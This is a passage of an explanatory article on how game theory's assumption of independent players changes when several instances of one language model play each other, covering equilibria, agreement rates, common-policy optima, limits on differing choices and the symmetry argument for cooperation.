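# Correlated play between instances of one AI model, and game theory's assumption of independent players

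## Independent players, and what changes when both are one model

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It was developed to study people, firms and states, and its standard tools assume that each party chooses independently. Software agents built on large language models, the text-trained programs behind today's chatbots, fit that assumption less well because many of them run on the same model. When two such agents meet in a negotiation or a market, both players may be copies of one model. Each copy, called an instance, has its own prompt and context and shares no memory with the others. Two instances with similar inputs tend to choose alike. Whether that helps them depends on whether the situation rewards matching or differing choices.

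### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. In the five games below, two players each move once, at the same time, without talking. All five games are symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and, if they swapped actions, they would also swap payoffs. In each cell, the first number is the first player's payoff.

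| Game | X | Y | Both X | First X, second Y | First Y, second X | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | yield | go straight | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Stag hunt | stag | hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Coordination | A | B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Anti-coordination | A | B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

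In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns one more by defecting whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but each gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Game theorists call a game with this conflict between individual and shared interests a social dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other yields, but each loses 10 if they crash. In the stag hunt, players need each other to catch a stag, but a player who hunts hare is sure of 3. Players are rewarded simply for making the same choice in the coordination game and different choices in the anti-coordination game. Chicken is a harsher variant of anti-coordination. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models the prisoner's dilemma and chicken with these payoffs.

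A player can choose its action at random, and the probabilities it uses are its mixed strategy, such as going straight one time in ten. The theory of such play rests on Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that each player "acts independently", without teaming up or communicating with the others.

The premise does its work in two places. One is the arithmetic of outcomes. If the first driver goes straight with probability p and the second with probability q, both go straight with probability p × q. In general, when player i uses mixed strategy sᵢ, the probability of a whole combination of actions is a product:

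P(a₁, …, aₙ) = s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ)

The other place is the definition of equilibrium. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Write uᵢ for player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everybody else. The condition is then

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ.

Both sides of the comparison use the same s₋ᵢ, so a player considering a change of plan compares payoffs as if everyone else's plan stays fixed. The independent-player assumption combines this condition with a second one, that each player's random draws are separate from the others'.

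Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, and that a symmetric game has one in which all players use the same strategy. To find this equilibrium in Chicken, suppose the other driver goes straight with probability q. Going straight then earns (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q on average, and yielding earns −q. A driver is willing to randomize only if these payoffs are equal, which gives q = 1/10. When both drivers go straight a tenth of the time, they crash once in a hundred encounters, and each driver's average payoff is −0.1.

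The product rule fails if both drivers act on the same random draw, so that they go straight together or yield together. With everything else unchanged, each still goes straight a tenth of the time, and an observer watching only one of them would notice no difference. But they now crash once in ten encounters, and the average payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the other half of the assumption, that the partner's move stays fixed while a player compares its options. Defection then gives the player a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates or defects. If the two moves always matched, each player would get 2 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a player may therefore treat its own choice as a guide to its partner's.

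### What a shared signal can and cannot repair

Textbooks have long had a way to relax the product rule. In correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the players may act on related pieces of random information. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, explain it through a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, provided that the others obey. For every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ, this requires

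Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which p is a product.

In chicken, a traffic light can coordinate the two drivers. Half the time it gives the first driver green and the second red, and half the time the reverse. Each driver does best to obey it if the other does, since stopping at red gets −1 rather than the −10 of a crash, and going on green gets 1 rather than 0. They never crash, and each averages 0, compared with −0.1 when they randomize independently in equilibrium.

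A signal need not reveal what the other player will do. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a milder version of chicken in which drivers get 6 each if both yield and nothing if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first driver goes straight, or only the second does. Each driver is told only its own move. A driver advised to yield can't tell whether the other will yield too, so it does better by following the advice, which yields 4 on average, than by going straight, which yields 3.5. Each player expects 5 overall, more than the 4⅔ of the symmetric Nash equilibrium. The scheme would fail if each driver could see the other's advice, because a driver who knew the other was about to yield would go straight.

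A shared signal does not make cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann considers two prisoners who watch the same coin toss, which decides which of them cooperates while the other defects. This arrangement fails because the one chosen to cooperate does better by defecting, getting 1 instead of 0 with the payoffs in the table above. Telling both to cooperate also fails, since a player who disobeys gets 3 instead of 2. Correlated equilibrium drops the product rule, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes that the others obey.

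In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play without communication, shared memory or a common signal, so they used Nash equilibrium as the benchmark. Players who score above it must be coordinating by some means other than an explicit device. The obvious candidates are the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the wording of the prompt, which the copies share from the start. A mediator such as a traffic light can assign players different parts by showing green to one driver and red to the other. Identical weights and prompts lead to the same advice for both players, so they can help the players match but can't assign them different parts.

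### How a language model picks an action

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A model asked to choose between A and B therefore has some probability of choosing each. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it sees to a probability for each action. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) define an "algorithmic player" in this way, as a function from inputs to distributions over actions.

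Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. The sampler divides every token's score by the temperature T, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If a one-token answer favors A over B by 9 to 1 at temperature 1, the odds become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and A comes up 98.8% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and A comes up 75% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature affects every token it writes, so no simple formula like this gives the odds of the final answer.

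Experimenters use different temperatures. Sinishaw and colleagues used 0.7 for their two-player games, except for one model that ran at its fixed default. Kundu and colleagues used 1 where they could control it, and Ballestero and colleagues used each model's default or recommended value. Instances of the same model may therefore play more or less alike from one paper to the next for reasons unrelated to strategy.

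The idea that human players literally choose at random always seemed implausible. Aumann doubted that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip, and preferred to interpret a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do. A language model does choose at random, whether or not the game requires it, though its frequencies often differ from those of an equilibrium.

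Two instances of a model can make different choices because their random draws differ, and their prompts or installations may differ too. One user might list the options in another order, add an instruction, or have already been talking to the model for an hour. Kundu and colleagues count two instances as exact copies only if they share the same base model, the same quantization (the rounding of a model's internal numbers to save memory), the same surrounding agent software and the same prompt. They consider it rare in practice for two such copies to meet.

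How an experimenter collects the choice also matters. Ballestero and colleagues asked for a single answer, so the sampler did the randomizing. Sinishaw and colleagues asked each instance to state probabilities for its actions, then calculated the expected payoff from the two stated strategies. That calculation uses the product rule, which treats the final moves as independent, so two instances can gain or lose from their likeness only by stating similar distributions.

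The basic measure of likeness is the agreement rate, the probability that two separate draws, from one model or from two, give the same answer. If one policy gives action a the probability π(a) and the other gives it π′(a), the agreement rate is

Σ π(a) × π′(a),

with the sum over all actions. In the coordination game this number is each player's expected payoff. In the anti-coordination game the payoff is one minus it. At the extreme, as Ballestero and colleagues point out, two users who deploy the same deterministic program with the same input get the best possible result when the game rewards matching and the worst possible when it rewards differing.

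A model's agreement with itself was estimated by sampling 50 answers per question and calculating the fraction of pairs that match. With 45 A's and 5 B's, that fraction is (45 × 44 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or 81.6%. The true rate for a policy that picks A nine times in ten and B otherwise is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

### Three meanings of "correlation"

Suppose two models, P and Q, each have half of a market. When offered a choice between A and B, Model P picks A 90% of the time and Model Q picks A 10% of the time. Instances get no information about their partners and don't try to guess.

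Two instances of P both pick A with probability 0.81 and both pick B with probability 0.01, so they match 82% of the time. Two instances of Q also match 82% of the time, usually on B. An instance of P and an instance of Q match only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A and B are equally common across the whole market, so independent players who picked each option at its market-average rate would match 50% of the time.

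**Separate draws from one policy.** For someone who knows that both instances run Model P on this prompt, the two choices are statistically independent. If one instance has just picked B, the chance that the other picks A is still 90%. They match so often only because they are alike, and neither draw carries information about the other. Independence could fail if the draws had a common source. A sampler's randomness comes from a seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, and two instances with the same seed, prompt and installation can produce identical text. The shared seed then works like the single draw that made the two drivers crash ten times as often. Sinishaw and colleagues ruled this out by giving their instances independent seeds.

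**Correlation for an observer who does not know the model.** An observer who knows that both instances run the same model, but not which model, initially gives each instance a 50% chance of picking A. After one of them picks A, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model is P, and the chance that the other also picks A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. For this observer the choices are strongly correlated, although the instances do not communicate. Aumann describes a human example in which two people went to the same business school, and a third player who does not know what the school teaches expects them to act alike but cannot guess how.

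Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, states the condition behind such cases. Let ωₐ and ω_b be what the two players have observed before they choose. The players act independently given those signals if

p(sₐ, s_b | ωₐ, ω_b) = p(sₐ | ωₐ) × p(s_b | ω_b).

He shows that if this holds and the signals are independent, the choices must be independent too, so any correlation in play comes from correlation in the signals. For instances of one model, the model's identity and the prompt serve as the signals.

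The size of the effect depends on how much the models differ and how their instances are paired. For a choice between two actions, let m be the average probability of A across the models in use and V the variance of that probability from model to model. Same-model pairs match with probability m² + (1 − m)² + 2V. Here m is 0.5 and V is 0.4² = 0.16, which gives 0.5 + 0.32 = 82%. If all models chose A equally often, V would be zero and the pairing would make no difference. If instances in this market meet at random, half the pairs are same-model and half are mixed, and the overall match rate is exactly 50%. Data on random encounters would therefore show no correlation, even though the same-model pairs match 82% of the time.

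The table gives the average payoff per player when these choices are applied to the five games. Because the market is evenly split, either of a game's two actions can take the place of A without changing the results.

| Game | Same-model pairs | Mixed-model pairs | Independent players at the market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
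| Stag hunt | 3.14 | 1.86 | 2.50 |
| Chicken | −4.10 | −0.90 | −2.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last row follows from the payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does, so the average depends only on how often players cooperate. Matching alone changes who gets what but not the total, so likeness raises the total in a prisoner's dilemma only if it makes somebody cooperate more. If A stands for cooperation, two instances of P earn 1.9 each and two instances of Q earn 1.1 each, but when P meets Q, P earns 0.3 and Q earns 2.7.

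A score above the Nash benchmark does not show that a model has reasoned about its partner. In the coordination row, same-model pairs score 0.82 out of habit alone, while the mixed equilibrium gives 0.50. To account for this, Ballestero and colleagues include a condition in which subjects name something, such as a city, with no reward for matching or differing. They treat agreement in that condition as the baseline and count only the change from it as a response to incentives.

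**A player's own belief that its partner will decide as it does** is a state of that player, and it can be present or absent whatever the match rate. *Intrinsic correlation in games* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg, 2008) derives correlation from players' beliefs about one another, and their beliefs about those beliefs, without any outside signal. A belief that links a player's own choice to its partner's is more contentious. Aumann asks how a player's choice could help it to guess what others will do, and answers that the player is relying on the information that led to the choice. In the example, an instance that doesn't know whether it is P or Q might take its own leaning towards A as a sign that it is P, and hence that a same-model partner is P as well. An instance that already knows it is P learns nothing from its own draw.

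Kundu and colleagues ran into the ambiguity when writing their prompts. Their first version told a model that it was some percentage "similar" to its opponent. In the written reasoning, they found at least three incompatible readings of this: a vague likeness of style or values, the probability that the two answers are correlated, and the probability that both players sample from the same distribution. They reworded the prompt until it referred to how the two players reason and reach conclusions.

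Which choice earns more can depend on the reading. Suppose the partner in a prisoner's dilemma is "100% similar". If that means the partner draws separately from the same distribution, and that distribution is known to produce cooperation nine times in ten, then defecting earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average and cooperating earns 1.8. If it means the two answers always coincide, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

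## What happens when every player must follow the same policy

A developer who releases a model sets one policy for all its instances. Each instance can still draw its moves separately, so the product rule may hold. But the developer cannot change how one instance would respond to a given input without changing the others, which breaks the other half of the independent-player assumption. The best shared policy can differ from the strategy that players would settle on if each could change its plan alone.

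### Two ways to judge a strategy

In a symmetric game, write u(s′, s) for the payoff of a player who uses strategy s′ while everybody else uses s. A symmetric Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s) for every alternative s′.

A common-policy optimum is a strategy that pays best if everyone uses it:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′) for every alternative s′.

Both conditions give all players the same strategy, s. In the first, one player switches to s′ while the others keep playing s, whereas in the second, all players switch together. Kundu and colleagues treat the two conditions as the ends of a scale that runs from unrelated players to exact copies. By Nash's theorem, every finite symmetric game has a strategy that meets the first condition. Every such game also has one that meets the second, because the payoff changes continuously with the strategy's probabilities,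 and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum.

Economists call the second condition Kantian equilibrium, a concept that John Roemer developed. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, traces the same formula to three lines of research with different justifications. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" holds that reasoning that leads one player to an action must lead every player in the same position to it. In team reasoning, players ask what the group should do and then do their part. Roemer's players follow a version of Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. Roemer's general definition compares the current play with one in which everyone changes in the same way, for instance by raising their effort by the same factor. In a game with a short list of actions, the change is that everyone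 switches to the same action.

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that Kantian players engage in "magical thinking", because they act as if their own choice could change what other people do. That objection doesn't apply to a developer, who does set the policy of every copy. Whether an instance should reason like a Kantian player during play is a separate dispute.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player cooperates with probability p. Each then earns

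2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p.

The payoff rises steadily with p, so the best common policy is to always cooperate, for a payoff of 2. The only equilibrium is to always defect, with a payoff of 1.

In chicken, let q be each driver's probability of going straight. A driver is as likely to win 1 by going straight alone as to lose 1 by yielding alone, so these outcomes cancel, and crashes bring the average payoff to −10q². The best common policy is never to go straight, which pays 0, while the equilibrium of q = 0.1 pays −0.1. A driver who could change plans alone would gain 1 by going straight while the other yielded. In Aumann's milder version of chicken, two yielding drivers get 6 each, so always yielding pays more than the 5 that his mediator could arrange.

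The stag hunt has three symmetric equilibria, in which all players hunt stag, all hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. If every player must hunt stag with the same probability p, each player's expected payoff is 4p² − 3p + 3, which is highest at p = 1. In this game, the best common policy is therefore also an equilibrium, and it has the highest payoff of the three.

| Game | Symmetric equilibria, with payoff | Common-policy optimum, with payoff | Best average payoff if strategies may differ |
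|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | always defect: 1 | always cooperate: 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | go straight 1 time in 10: −0.1 | always yield: 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | always stag: 4; always hare: 3; stag 3 times in 4: 3 | always stag: 4 | 4 |
| Coordination | always A: 1; always B: 1; toss a coin: 0.5 | always A or always B: 1 | 1 |
| Anti-coordination | toss a coin: 0.5 | toss a coin: 0.5 | 1 |

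In four of the five games, two players following the same policy can do as well on average as any two separately programmed players. The exception is anti-coordination, where the players need to choose differently. If each independently picks A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. Separately programmed players could differ every time, with one always picking A and the other always picking B.

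In the coordination row, "always A" and "always B" tie for first place. This is no problem for a model whose policy already specifies one of them, but players who each work out the optimum separately may break the tie differently. Istrate measures the loss with a "price of miscoordination", the best common payoff divided by what players get when they mix among tied optima. With r tied actions and k players, this ratio can reach r to the power k − 1. Three players who each choose at random among three equally good meeting places can therefore expect as little as a ninth of the best common payoff.

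### When the optimum is also an equilibrium

The two answers differ in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken because what is good for one player can be bad for the other. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff, as the members of a team might. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that the two answers do not conflict in such games. If no small change to the common policy would raise the payoff, no single player can gain by deviating from it, however large the deviation.

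The proof compares one player's change with everybody's. Suppose n players all use s, and each now shifts a small probability ε to some other strategy s′. The chance that exactly one player ends up using s′ is about nε. The chance that two or more do so is of order ε², which becomes negligible as ε shrinks. For small ε, therefore,

change in the team's payoff ≈ nε × (change when one player alone switches to s′).

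The slope of the common payoff in the direction of s′ is n times one player's gain from deviating. If a single player could gain, the slope would be positive and the payoff would improve if every player moved slightly toward s′, so s would not be a local optimum.

This matters for machine learning, where engineers often train one set of parameters for a whole team of agents and improve it in small steps. Once such training reaches a local optimum, the team's result can improve only if at least two agents change their policies.

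The converse is false. In the coordination game, it is an equilibrium for both players to toss a coin, because a player whose partner tosses a coin matches half the time whatever it does. But tossing a coin is the worst policy they could share. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis that must both drive to the same place because each group of passengers needs two cars.

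When payoffs differ, the slope of the common-policy payoff has two parts:

(a player's gain from its own switch) + (n − 1) × (its gain when one other player switches).

With common payoffs these two gains are equal, which explains the earlier factor of n. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1 from its own switch and gains 2 from its partner's. The net gain is 1, which is the slope of the expected payoff, 1 + p. A player deciding alone counts only the loss of 1 from its own switch.

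Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" shows how much the outcome depends on who gets the reward. Each of twenty people may send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if nobody else sends. If everybody sends with probability p, each person wins with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹. Istrate shows that this is highest at p = 1/20, which gives each person a 1.9% chance and means that somebody wins 38% of the time. Yet a person who always sends while the other 19 follow that policy wins 38% of the time. Sending carries no penalty, so in the only symmetric equilibrium everyone sends and nobody wins.

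Now suppose that the twenty people share the prize equally, whoever wins it. If the other 19 each send with probability 1/20, the group's chance of winning is 38% whether the last person sends or stays out, so the same policy is now an equilibrium, as the theorem implies.

Real teams rarely have exactly equal payoffs, but Emmons and colleagues show that their result weakens gradually as payoffs diverge. If every payoff lies within ε of a common-payoff game, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from that game's local optimum. They give a similar limit for players who only approximate the optimum. If the players' combined strategy is within a total variation distance δ of the optimum, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any event differ by at most δ, no player can gain more than 4δ times the largest absolute payoff in the game. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a distance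 of 0.01, the limit is 0.04.

These limits are too loose to be useful for a social dilemma. The common-payoff game closest to the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 1.5 when only one of them defects. That is 1.5 away from the true payoffs of 0 and 3, so the theorem allows a gain of up to 3 from deviating, while the actual gain is 1. The theorem may be useful for copies that serve one owner, since their payoffs may be close enough to common, but not for copies that bargain for rival customers.

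The result also holds for contests between teams. If several taxi firms compete, each firm runs all its taxis on a single policy, and no firm can do better by changing its policy slightly, then no single taxi can improve its firm's result by departing from that policy.

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several may still gain by changing together. In the anti-coordination game, if the players choose A with probabilities p and q, they differ with probability p + q − 2pq. When q is one half, this probability is one half for every p, so if both players choose A half the time, neither can raise it alone. If one leans towards A by a small amount ε and the other leans towards B by the same amount, it rises to ½ + 2ε². Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, except in games with certain ties, when players are allowed to use different strategies, a locally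 optimal common policy remains locally optimal if and only if it is deterministic.

A deterministic optimum can be stable in this way even when a very different set of choices would earn more. Suppose ten robots each earn 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If all ten randomize between b and c with the same probabilities, they produce the better pattern at most 39% of the time. The best common policy is therefore for all of them to choose a, and small departures from it lower their expected payoff.

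Instability can help a designer who can assign roles, but it is a hazard when the copies' owners adjust them separately. Suppose a change in the anti-coordination game makes A slightly more attractive to both players. Each player now does best against a coin-tossing partner by always choosing A. If both switch to A at once, their chance of choosing differently drops from one half to zero.

To see how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates test games. They drew 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When all payoffs were random, the best common policy they found was mixed, and hence unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the number of players and actions. In games built to reward matching, it was never mixed. They then changed the payoffs of the unstable games by a vanishingly small amount, chosen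 to do the most harm, and let all players switch to their best replies simultaneously. The expected payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average. Random payoffs represent real tasks poorly, so the difference between the two kinds of game matters more than the percentages.

### A ceiling on choosing different targets

The limit on two-action anti-coordination is the smallest case of a more general one. Suppose N agents each pick one of K targets, drawing independently from the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and succeed only if no two pick the same target. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) derive the highest possible chance of success in *Theory of Scene*.

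With two agents, the chance of a clash is their agreement rate, Σ pₖ². Because the probabilities add up to 1,

Σ pₖ² = 1/K + Σ (pₖ − 1/K)².

The last term can't be negative, so the agents clash at least 1/K of the time. They clash least when they choose each target with equal probability.

Equal probabilities are also best for more than two agents. Take two targets with unequal probabilities a and b and give both the average of the two. The chance that all agents pick different targets depends on a and b only through their sum, which stays the same, and their product, which rises. Evening out any inequality therefore never hurts. With equal probabilities, the second agent avoids the first one's target with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The ceiling is

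(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

| Agents | Targets | Highest chance that all targets differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% |

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. The number of pairs that could clash grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so a hundred agents need more than 7,000 targets to have an even chance of avoiding every clash.

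The limit is tighter when the task is repeated. Two agents can clear eight targets in four steps if they never clash. Even if they choose with equal probability among the remaining targets at each step, their chance of avoiding every clash is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Yuan and colleagues, who test the problem on language models in an environment called DivvyBench, stress that the limit depends only on the numbers of agents and targets. No choice of model, shared prompt or temperature can raise it as long as the agents draw from the same distribution.

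Most policies fall well short of the ceiling, and deterministic copies with equal inputs never succeed at all. Matching has no such ceiling.

This asymmetry conflicts with the usual game-theoretic view of matching and differing. Ballestero and colleagues show that players who ignore the names of the actions can only choose uniformly at random. With eight options, two such players differ 7/8 of the time and match 1/8 of the time, so differing seems easier. Once players may use the names, they can agree to always take the first option on the list, which raises their matching rate from 1/8 to 1. But when two agents must follow the same policy, names don't help them differ, and their rate of differing stays at 7/8.

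To beat the ceiling, agents need different distributions. For two agents whose distributions are a total variation distance δ apart, Yuan and colleagues prove that

P(differ) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/K and P(match) ≤ 1 − δ.

Two agents are certain to match only if δ = 0, and certain to differ only if δ = 1, which means that neither ever picks a target the other might pick. In the previous section's market, Model P picks A 90% of the time and Model Q 10%, so the distance is 0.8 and a mixed pair can match at most 20% of the time. It actually matched 18% of the time.

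Agents that follow the same policy can have different distributions over actions if they receive different inputs. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots on one team that reach a resource only one of them can use. If both act cautiously, one of them gets it at random. If only one acts aggressively, that robot takes it, and if both do, they destroy it. Each robot privately knows whether its own need is high or low, with equal probability. The resource is worth 6 to the team if a robot with high need gets it and 4 if a robot with low need does.

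If both robots are always cautious, the team averages 5. Under the best shared plan, a robot with low need is always cautious and a robot with high need is aggressive one time in six, which gives 5.04. (Emmons and colleagues report 4.28 for this plan, but their stated payoffs give 5.04.) If the designer can tell the robots apart and lets only the first one be aggressive when its need is high, the average is 5.25. In this example, letting robots act on private information under a shared plan adds only a sixth as much as assigning them roles.

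Sometimes a team needs only a few distinct roles. In another example, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The group of guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. A group scores 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 for only drink, and 0 for no drink. If all four butlers must follow the same policy, the best plan is for each to hold food with probability 0.41, which gives an average of 1.66 per group. If only butlers at opposite corners must share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group gets 2.

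### Copies as one forgetful player

Game theorists also describe a common policy using one player in place of many. This player makes every copy's decision in turn but can't remember having made the earlier ones. Because all the occasions look the same, the player has to choose with the same probabilities each time. Decision points that a player can't tell apart form an information set, and a player who loses information it once had has imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses "absentmindedness" for the special case of a player who can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before.

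The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In a simple version, a driver passes two identical exits and doesn't know at either one whether it is the first or the second. Only the second leads home. Getting home is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0. Always exiting or never exiting scores 0, because the driver either leaves too early or passes both exits. If the driver exits with probability x, the chance of getting home is (1 − x)x, which reaches its maximum of ¼ at x = ½. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are like two copies that must act differently, but here they must also do so in the right order, so the best result is half of what two copies get in the anti-coordination game.

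*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to software. When many users run the same program, it can be useful to treat all its instances as one agent, even though no instance has the others' information. The paper's example is a system that recommends content on many people's phones and cannot contact the phones during the day. Its owner wants to learn what people like. Under a deterministic policy, every phone would show the same item and the owner would learn very little, so each phone should randomize. A single decision maker with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomize, but imperfect recall can create one.

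Finding the best common policy means maximizing a polynomial. The expected payoff is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's payoff times the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. A forgetful player's probabilities appear several times in the same product, once for each visit or each copy, so the payoff is a polynomial such as −10q² or 2x(1 − x). Tewolde and colleagues show the converse, that any polynomial in the players' probabilities is the payoff of some game with imperfect recall. Finding the best common policy is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

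With perfect recall, a computer can find a single player's best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Approximating the best plan is also hard in general. Unless NP and ZPP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same, no algorithm can guarantee a result within whatever margin of the optimum is chosen in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision. This holds even when the player has only one information set and no path through the game is longer than three moves. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

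Istrate proved that finding the best common policy is NP-hard even with two players. In the proof, two players each name a point in a network, and both earn 1 if a line joins their points and 0 otherwise. If the largest group of points that are all joined to one another has k members, then by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the best common policy earns 1 − 1/k. The players can achieve this by choosing uniformly within that group. A method that found the best common policy in every game would therefore also find the size of the largest such group in any network, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. When every point is joined to every other, the game is the two-agent target problem, and with eight points the formula gives 7/8 again. Istrate also shows that the problem is easy in games that pay players only when their actions match, because the best common policy is to always choose the action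 with the highest payoff.

Requiring players to be alike contributes to the difficulty. If a common-payoff game is given as a complete payoff table and the players may use different strategies, the designer only has to find the largest entry. But complete tables are practical only for small teams, because their size grows exponentially with the number of players. A common policy leaves far fewer combinations to search.

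In practice, designers look for local optima. Tewolde and colleagues studied policies that meet a weaker condition, that the forgetful player cannot gain by changing only its present move. If the player has suitable beliefs about which occasion it is facing, these policies are exactly the points where the payoff has no upward slope in any permitted direction. Finding one approximately is still hard in the worst case, but it is probably not NP-hard for many standard games, including the absent-minded driver.

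The best common policy always passes this test, but very bad ones can pass it too. In one example, a player can earn 5 only by going left on one occasion and right on the next. Always going to the center passes the test even though it earns nothing, because changing only one of the two moves doesn't help. Choosing left or right with equal probability each time would earn 1.25 on average.

Restarting the search from different points reduces the risk of ending in such a place. Emmons and colleagues ran a standard optimizer and a simulation of evolving populations ten times each on every test game. A single run found the best of the twenty solutions in 24% to 93% of games, depending on their type and size. Ten runs of either method found it in at least 87% of games of every type and size. The games had at most five players and five actions, and the best of the twenty solutions may not be the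 true optimum.

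## Whether a player should treat its own choice as evidence of its copy's

A developer who sets one policy for both players in a prisoner's dilemma will have them cooperate. An instance that has to choose during play can't control its copy's choice. But if it expects the copy to choose as it does, it might reason that each of them will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Philosophers and game theorists have debated this reasoning mostly with human players in mind.

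### The argument from symmetry

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to a 1966 book by Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly. Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each for a single move to play against the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their encounter and two defectors $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. The friends could not consult one another. His argument for cooperating goes roughly like this:

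1. All the players face the same problem and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning settles the answer, it gives everyone the same answer.
3. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. So reasoning leads everyone to cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the second step to arithmetic. A girl and a boy on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Before she finishes the division, the girl already knows that if the answer turns out to be 49, the boy will write down 49 too. Hofstadter says the same of a player sitting in front of sealed envelopes that contain everyone else's moves. If the player switches to cooperation, it changes its estimate of what is in the envelopes but not their contents. The players must also count on one another to reason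 this way, and Hofstadter calls players who do so superrational.

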